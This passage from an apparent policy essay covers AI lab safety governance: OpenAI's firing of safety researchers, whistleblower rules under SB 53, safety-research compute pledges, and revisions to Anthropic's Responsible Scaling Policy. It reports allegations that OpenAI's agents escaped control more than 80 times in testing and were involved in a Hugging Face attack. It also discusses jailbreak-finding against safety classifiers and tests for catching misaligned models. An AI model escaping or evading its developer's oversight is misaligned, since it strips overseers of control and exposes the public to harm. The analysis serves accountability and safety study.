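California's attorney general takes a much harsher view. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial. OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer,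 according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the emails as evidence, and the public might learn who received them and exactly what the employees requested.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of two outside groups that examined the incident at OpenAI's request.

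OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with journalists, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

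The three gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, and denied sharing any. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

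In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that they had followed the company's norms as they then stood. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for it as the work went on. They also denied being the source of a press leak about a new model's design. They were most concerned about the effect on former colleagues, who they said had become "afraid to speak".

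The two accounts overlap in that both concern the handling of information, and the dispute is largely over whether OpenAI had permitted what the three did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the work with METR or to the incident. However, OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which leaves open the possibility that this work was part of it (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

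As of 9 October, OpenAI hadn't disclosed which policies the three broke, what information was involved or what its investigation found. Korbak said he had received nothing in writing, and METR declined to comment. So an outsider can't tell whether the company punished researchers for being inconvenient or enforced a reasonable rule against people who happened to work on safety. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about information, and safety staff can break them like anyone else. It may also have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees in public.

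OpenAI's dismissal of three employees could discourage reporting even if the company was entirely right. Staff who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals will sensibly avoid anything that resembles it, including legitimate contact with outside evaluators. The evidence that this has happened is thin, since it comes mainly from those three. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of slowing frontier development, so until recently plenty of staff were willing to disagree with the industry in public. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many internal safety reports it received each month before and after October. It could also reduce the fear, without discussing anyone's case, by writing down what employees may share with outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions.

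### Anthropic's policy and California's law

Anthropic has a written policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company posted an updated version of the reporting policy in March 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some whistleblowers, and it already applied to OpenAI at the time of the incident and the dismissals.

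| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
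| Who receives the report | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
| What happens after retaliation | Anthropic enforces its own rule | The employee can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees after winning |

The details of Anthropic's policy in the table come largely from an analysis by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. AIWI notes that the policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not published at the time of the analysis. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, although in a small team a detailed report may still reveal who wrote it.

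Unlike a release manager, the Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal duty to look after the framework. But the officer isn't necessarily independent of management. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anthropic partly addressed this in that month's version of its scaling policy by promising a way for reports about the officer's own conduct to reach the board.

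Employees who expect to lose a great deal of money by speaking out may stay silent even if their company has a good anti-retaliation policy. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of the race between AI developers. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to do so. That isn't necessarily retaliation, since people often lose some unvested shares when they leave a company.

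SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

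The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Of the protections discussed here, this comes closest to a duty to answer, because the company must report its progress, though it doesn't have to fix the problem.

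### Would these protections have changed the outcome?

A policy like Anthropic's might have slightly helped the two employees who emailed executives, because their warning could have gone to an officer responsible for the safety framework instead of to people who wanted the tests finished. But the policy covers only breaches of the framework. If OpenAI's framework didn't promise to monitor internal tests of this kind, the officer could have correctly replied that there was no breach to investigate.

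Under SB 53, the employees would have had trouble showing a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires, because "we aren't monitoring these tests properly" is a much weaker claim. They might have done better by reporting a breach of the Act. A large developer breaches the Act if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, which must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The state's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would support such a report if those policies were part of the published framework.

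The more promising part of the law is the quarterly report to directors. If the employees had used the anonymous channel in March, the directors would have known by the end of June, before the tests resumed in July. If they had waited until late May, their report might have reached the directors too late. The directors, who must put OpenAI's mission first in safety decisions, might have decided differently from the executives. This is the most plausible way a formal protection could have prevented the attack, but it depends on the employees choosing that channel and on directors acting on a summary of a problem that executives had already dismissed.

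Neither protection would have helped much with the May observation. The team didn't need anonymity or a lawyer, and a whistleblower law doesn't help when nobody realises there is something to report. OpenAI's new escalation rules and automatic alerts address that failure much more directly.

Anthropic's policy protects people who report a breach of its framework. A similar policy at OpenAI would have covered the three dismissed researchers only if the company had dismissed them for reporting such a breach. OpenAI itself would also have decided whether that had happened, and it says that it doesn't retaliate.

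SB 53 offers more protection, and the three probably count as covered employees, given their jobs. If they had warned a manager about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, they could sue and try to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. It would have to produce the policies, the dates and the results of its investigation, because general statements about a "breach of trust" would not be enough.

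However, SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures, so telling METR something isn't in itself protected, even when the company has asked METR to investigate. For now, a safety researcher's protection in these conversations depends mostly on the company's own rules. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with their recommendations.

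## Safety research as something a company owes

Clear escalation rules help a company use the safety methods it already has. For some dangers, though, nobody has a reliable method yet, and someone has to do the research to find one.

Most duties that people assign to AI companies call for caution, such as testing a model before release or pausing when a test goes badly. A company could meet all of these duties by building nothing. A duty to do safety research is more demanding, because the company has to spend money, computing power and skilled people's time on finding something out. It is also harder to define, since research can fail even when the researchers do everything right.

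### The argument for a research duty

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company creates a serious risk.
2. Nobody yet has adequate methods to control it.
3. The company has the models, computing power and staff to look for those methods.
4. So the company should fund that research and publish the results.

Companies have largely conceded the first premise. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit that year also recognised that frontier developers are responsible for ensuring their systems are safe.

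No single company creates the whole risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this point to explain why the company won't promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry unless others do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, although it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. It is a much weaker argument against doing safety research, because a published method for catching a deceptive model can make competitors' models safer too. So a company that declines to pause because its competitors would continue has, if anything, a stronger duty to do this research.

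In support of the second premise, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list several unsolved problems in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). Researchers can't yet explain in detail why a large model produces a given answer. More capable models can exploit weaknesses in human supervision, for instance by producing convincing but false output. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the capability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies can't solve these problems just by training bigger models, and that many of the problems had been comparatively little studied.

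That list is three years old, but Anthropic's policy still supports the premise. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, or which protections would then be enough.

But the premise doesn't hold for every risk. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack were worried about tests the company could have monitored with software it already owned. A company shouldn't get credit for researching better monitoring while it leaves its existing monitoring switched off.

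Figures on computing spending readily support the third premise. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Frontier developers also have their newest models months before anyone else can study them. But being able to do the research shows only that the company could help, not that it has a duty to. It also leaves open whether the company should do the work itself or give outsiders the money and access to do it.

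The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If a company creates a risk that nobody can control, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. A drug company that can't show its medicine is safe isn't allowed to sell it just because it funds more research. Bengio and colleagues would likewise require developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. A research duty therefore makes most sense as a condition for continuing, in addition to the duties of caution. People who want frontier development to stop will think this duty is too weak, and people who think the risks are small will reject the argument's first premise. It should appeal most to those who take the risks seriously but expect development to continue.

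The duty could also depend on how large the risk is. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes thresholds for AI research done by AI systems. If a company's work crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. Sceptics might accept this version more easily, because a company would pay nothing until the danger appears. But research takes time, so a company that starts only at the threshold may get its results too late.

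A company could fund safety research and keep the results to itself, so publishing needs its own justification. The main reasons to publish are that other developers face the same problems and that outsiders can find mistakes. Some exceptions are sensible, such as withholding a paper that explains exactly how a safety filter works, because it may help people get around the filter.

### Four forms of the duty

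"Do enough safety research" is too vague to hold a company to, as is "be fair". People have proposed several more specific versions, but a company could technically meet each of them without doing much.

| Form | Example | How a company could comply cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget | A third of spending on AI research and development | Count existing work, such as content moderation, as safety |
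| Share of compute | A quarter of its computing power | Run large experiments that teach it little |
| Dated research goals | A named result by a named date | Set easy goals, or withdraw hard ones |
| Support for outsiders | Grants, or access to unreleased models | Choose friendly researchers, or give access too late |

In the best-known proposal for a share of budget, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They didn't calculate how much research the unsolved problems would need, so the third is a judgement about priorities. It also covers a wide range of work, including research on bias and on defending society against misuse, so a company could probably get some way towards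 a third by relabelling what it already does.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes a legal minimum share of compute for safety research. The minimum would start low, such as at 5%, and rise to about 25% if the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. Compute is easier to measure than budgets because the amount a project uses doesn't depend on how accountants classify it.

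Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This gives some idea of the distance to these targets, since a third would be more than five times as much. However, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort. A team of fifty people who study small models might use hardly any compute. The estimate also covers only one week, and Anthropic made it itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

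The 6% is a share of research compute. The share of all compute would be lower, because much of a company's compute serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 4% on other research. That 4% is about 6% of the company's research compute (4/68 ≈ 0.06). Two companies' percentages are comparable only if both are shares of the same kind of total.

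More compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research, which makes models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking compute from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the company can hand its research chips over to customers. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research would still leave it at about 71% of its former speed. The delay would also give safety research more time.

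In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers if customers would get less than 63.5% of the compute once frontier development had finished. Above that share, customers would lose so much from a delay that taking the compute from them immediately causes the smaller loss. In one scenario, extra safety compute taken from customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting figures are assumptions, as is the rate at which research makes AI safer, so the model is not evidence that a given share of compute would have this effect, though it is more useful for showing who would bear the loss.

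### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the most prominent promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the compute it had promised and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources' account fits Leike's.

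These reports couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its pledge, because the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could have given the team little at first and planned to catch up later, or moved the work to other teams. This is a weakness in the pledge, which set no interim targets and so gave the team no earlier date on which it could say that the company was behind.

The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they fix the amount of compute at its 2023 level while the company keeps growing. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled every nine months. Four years is 48 months, or 5.33 doublings, so its capacity would grow about 40 times:

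2^(48/9) ≈ 40

A fifth of the original stock would then be about 0.5% (20%/40) of the company's final stock. Growth may well have been faster. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, it would be 81 times larger after four years and the share would be about 0.25%.

The phrase "over four years" is ambiguous too. OpenAI might have meant that a fifth of its 2023 chips would work on the problem for the whole period, or that it would spread the equivalent of one year's use of those chips over four years. Many readers probably took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. With doubling every nine months, the three readings give very different results:

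| Reading | Share at the start | Share after four years | Share of all compute used in the four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, throughout | 20% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| One year's use of those chips, spread evenly | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |

OpenAI may have had honest reasons for its wording. A company can plan for a fixed amount more easily than for a share of an unknown future total, and the amount was large for a research team in 2023. A fixed amount can also be provided early. Gan finds that safety compute should usually be high at the start relative to the compute that serves customers, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk. But this advantage depends on the researchers getting the compute early, and by Leike's account they were short of it in the first year.

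A better pledge would state what share of which total the company will devote, over what period, and when it will publish the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish a breakdown of its compute every two weeks and that an outside auditor check it against the company's logs. The public would then have learned how much compute OpenAI's researchers were getting without the researchers having to resign or talk to journalists.

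### Research goals with dates

Anthropic promises results rather than resources. Since February 2026 its policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and government policy. Most have a target date. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will openly grade its own progress.

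One of Anthropic's goals has already produced a result. The company uses safety filters called classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in this reward scheme combined. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success.

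According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company completed the goal on 6 October. It built an automated system and compared it with what people had submitted between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions that a safe model shouldn't answer with each of three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas people had weeks or months.

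This is a much better promise than "we will invest in safety research", because Anthropic named a test in advance and could have failed it. Still, the result is a bit narrower than the goal, which covered both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reported a comparison only for its biological weapons classifiers. Beating the best submission on each question is also not quite the same as matching everything that hundreds of people found, since a weaker jailbreak may reveal a separate flaw. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall, but it had also set the goal and run the comparison, and it had yet to publish the details when it announced the result in October.

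Other goals have gone less smoothly. Anthropic moved the deadline for part of a security project from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. It finished a report on how long to keep customers' data three days early, then decided not to set a follow-up goal. It considered a set of policy proposals complete on 8 July, a week after the target date.

The most important change concerned alignment, where the unsolved problems are probably hardest. Anthropic had aimed by 1 October 2026 to check its training data systematically against the published document that describes how its Claude models should behave, and to test thoroughly whether its methods would catch a misaligned model. On 19 October it retired the goal. It said it had tested its methods less extensively than intended, and had stopped running the data checks routinely because they found nothing that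 its other reviews had missed. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, and Anthropic was open about what it hadn't done. But the roadmap it published that day (Anthropic 2026) set no new dated goal for alignment. The company said only that it was considering which goals would work best and would keep the roadmap up to date.

Outsiders have few ways to correct Anthropic's grades. The company's risk reports must discuss changed and missed goals, and a third party reviews its compliance with the policy about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not the quality of the research. Employees are better placed, since all full-time staff can read the roadmap without the public version's redactions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the goals aren't commitments, and that the policy's official commitments aren't really commitments either. The complaint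 seems too harsh about the jailbreak goal, which Anthropic met early, but fair about the alignment goal, which it could drop without breaking any promise.

Strict commitments would cause problems too. Researchers often learn halfway through a project that they asked the wrong question, and a company that could never drop a goal would set only goals it was sure to meet. A reasonable compromise might be to let the company change its goals but have someone outside the company decide whether it met them.

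### What counts as safety research

Every version of the duty depends on a definition of safety research, and a company has an obvious interest in a broad one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use. The figure matches the 2023 pledge but has little to do with it. Monitoring is a control on models the company already runs. It may prevent more harm next month than any research project would, but it doesn't produce the new methods that the argument for a research duty is about. If a company could count monitoring towards its share, it might meet a 20% target without doing any research.

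Research that makes models more capable can look like safety research. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety tests. Where the match is close, a company can improve its safety score just by training a more capable model.

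Scores on several popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was much weaker for tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. On tests of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, more capable models were generally less safe. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should aim at improvements that don't come automatically with greater capability.

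A safety test still has some value when its scores closely match general capability, because a model that becomes more truthful by becoming more capable is still more truthful. But a company that owes the public safety research shouldn't be able to meet that obligation with progress it would have made anyway for commercial reasons.

Real safety research can also speed up capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it then helped make chatbots commercially successful. A duty to do more such research could make the dangers arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, since the company knows far more about its research than the regulator does.

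The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute, and an auditor would only have to check that they had. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The AI Futures Project admits that this could make the research less useful, because companies might keep their best models and code out of experiments they had to publish. Published capability research could also still speed up the whole industry. That is one reason to start at 5%, where little would go wrong even if all the work advanced capabilities.

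Dean and Larsen instead count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This strict rule closes the loophole, but a company would get no credit for, for example, a better way to supervise models if it also made them more useful. Companies might then prefer safety research that nobody wants to use. Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects they had classed as not advancing capabilities. This may be the most practical suggestion, because outside experts can judge 30 descriptions more easily than they can agree on a definition.

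### Whether public bodies should do it instead

Even if companies owe the public research on safety, they may not be best placed to do it. A company chooses which questions to ask, and it has little reason to look for evidence that its next product is too dangerous to release. It may also prefer work that will be useful before the next launch. Universities and government institutes can spend longer on a problem and have less to lose from an unwelcome answer. Bengio and colleagues called on public funders as well as companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Besides ordinary grants, they suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, promises to buy a solution if someone develops it.

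Public researchers usually can't see unreleased models or how a company trains them, and few could afford the compute to repeat a large experiment. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, for instance, used three generations of its own classifiers and months of confidential submissions, so an outside team could have done it only with the company's help.

Companies could still pay for research that others choose and carry out. They could donate compute to nonprofits, as the AI Futures Project would allow, or they could pay a tax. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A tax has the advantage that a company can't reduce its bill by redefining safety. It would also reach developers who have promised nothing, and these may do the least safety research.

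Whether a company should do safety research itself or fund others to do it probably depends on the problem. Only the company can do some of the work on its own safeguards and unreleased models, so it should do that work itself. For research that doesn't need access to the company's systems, such as theory or experiments on models anyone can download, its duty is mainly to provide funding. Outsiders could do other research if the company gave them access, including most attempts to show that its safety methods don't work. For that research, access may be more useful than money, provided that the researchers are free to publish results the company dislikes.

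## How companies turned principles into procedures

Anthropic's dated research goals are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the fullest public record of a company trying to turn a value into a working process. OpenAI and Google have similar frameworks, and the drug company AstraZeneca has put its AI principles through an audit. For each company, it helps to ask what triggers action, who decides, what the company records, who checks, and what happened when following the procedure meant giving something up. The last question is usually the most informative, because almost any company will follow a rule that requires no sacrifice.

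### Anthropic's early if-then rules

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It turned the aim of avoiding catastrophe into if-then promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have stronger protections in place before releasing it. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

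In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and without these a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This may well have produced better tests, but it also relaxed a deadline the company had missed.

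The if-then rule had its first real test in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it activated its third safety level. This added costly protections, namely classifiers that block answers about biological weapons and tighter security for model weights. Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had lowered part of the security standard by amending a footnote. The level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal the weights. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor.

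The next threshold was harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling out that ability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An if-then rule works only when someone can tell whether its condition has been met. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy.

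### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 replaced most of the if-then promises with regular risk reports and public goals. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, keeps this division.

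| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model crosses a capability threshold, or the company can't rule it out | The calendar, with a risk report every three to six months, or the arrival of a significantly more capable model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the company's trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing |
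| What the company records | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A risk report on all public models and the riskier internal ones |
| Who checks | Outsiders review compliance with the procedure about once a year | The same, with an outside review of the risk report itself in some cases |
| If protections fall short | The company must restrict or pause the model until it fixes them | The company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and may pause |

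The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits too much for an outside researcher to judge it. Anthropic can also commission a review voluntarily, as it did with METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one part of the February report.

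A less conventional check comes from the staff. Anthropic must show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version and object if the cuts are misleading. This could work quite well for omissions a researcher would notice, if employees feel free to object. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

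Anthropic's public goals have weaker backing. The company says only that falling short of them would "reflect poorly" on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance.

### The case for the change

The main argument for the change is that it was honest. If Anthropic believed that pausing while others continued would only let the least careful developer set the pace, it was right to say so. Outsiders who plan around a promise are worse off if the company secretly expects to break it than if it admits in advance that it might.

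Version 3 also requires Anthropic to disclose more. Under the older policy, the company could report that a model was below the threshold and say little about the remaining risk. A risk report must now cover how a model could cause harm, how well the protections work and how much risk is left. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

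Anthropic kept at least one promise to stop. It must delay development and release if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that situation, a pause wouldn't put a less careful company in the lead.

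### The case against it

The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the old promise. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and policymakers could cite it as evidence that a leading developer would accept a binding limit. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A framework that lets a company proceed because its competitors do is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

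Promises of this kind are valuable mainly because they hold when they are hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". But changing a rule in advance is better than changing it the week before a release, when the reasons would be much harder to trust.

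Anthropic's remaining promise to pause may rarely apply. It depends on clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which competitors have strong reasons to hide, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information it needs. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear enough.

Earlier versions of the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without comparable ones, so the promise was less absolute than either side sometimes suggests. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. It could have kept that exception and made it more precise. The argument about competitors justifies an exception for cases where a pause would do no good, but it doesn't obviously justify making most pauses optional.

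The effect of the change depends on the danger. If a model could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, a threshold Anthropic already treats as relevant, the company still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. If a model could help well-funded teams design new ones, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more uses. But its recommendation for the industry is more demanding, and would probably require security at about the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. Anthropic has therefore published both what it thinks safety would take and the lower standard it is prepared to promise, which is unusually frank and lets critics measure the gap precisely.

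### Thresholds that can move

Even a company that wants to follow its thresholds has to define them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the researchers' productivity or doubling progress, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the latter.

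Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18. Doubling the number of researchers would probably achieve much less, because some work has to wait for experiments to finish.

Under version 3.4, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by thezvi (2026), describes one test the company uses for this, in which models try to find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace the staff. Its best internal model, which it calls Model 2 and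 doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for an earlier model called Mythos Preview. Scores like these make it easier to see when models are getting close to the threshold, although Anthropic chose both the problems and the 85% figure.

The threshold for new biological weapons also changed between February and July. The February wording covered models that significantly help a capable team, while the July wording covers only models that can substitute for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need. thezvi worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help. But the July wording is broader in one respect, since it includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, whereas the February wording required far more damage.

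thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it hasn't. This flexibility, which many people would call good judgement, is risky because a company under pressure to release a model will find it easy to believe the model is harmless. Companies agree on thresholds in advance to avoid having that argument under such pressure. thezvi would still let companies relax their rules, but wants much better evidence first and some willingness to put up with burdens that seem silly at the time.

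Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary that cites the Financial Times. If that part is the threshold for automated research, a heavily redacted risk report would now require outside review.

### Eleven months without filters

In its second risk report under the new policy, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The classifiers were the central protection it had introduced in May 2025. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, and Anthropic uses the results in training.

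*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought a person with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April.

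The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers would not have seen the traffic unless they went back to the raw transcripts.

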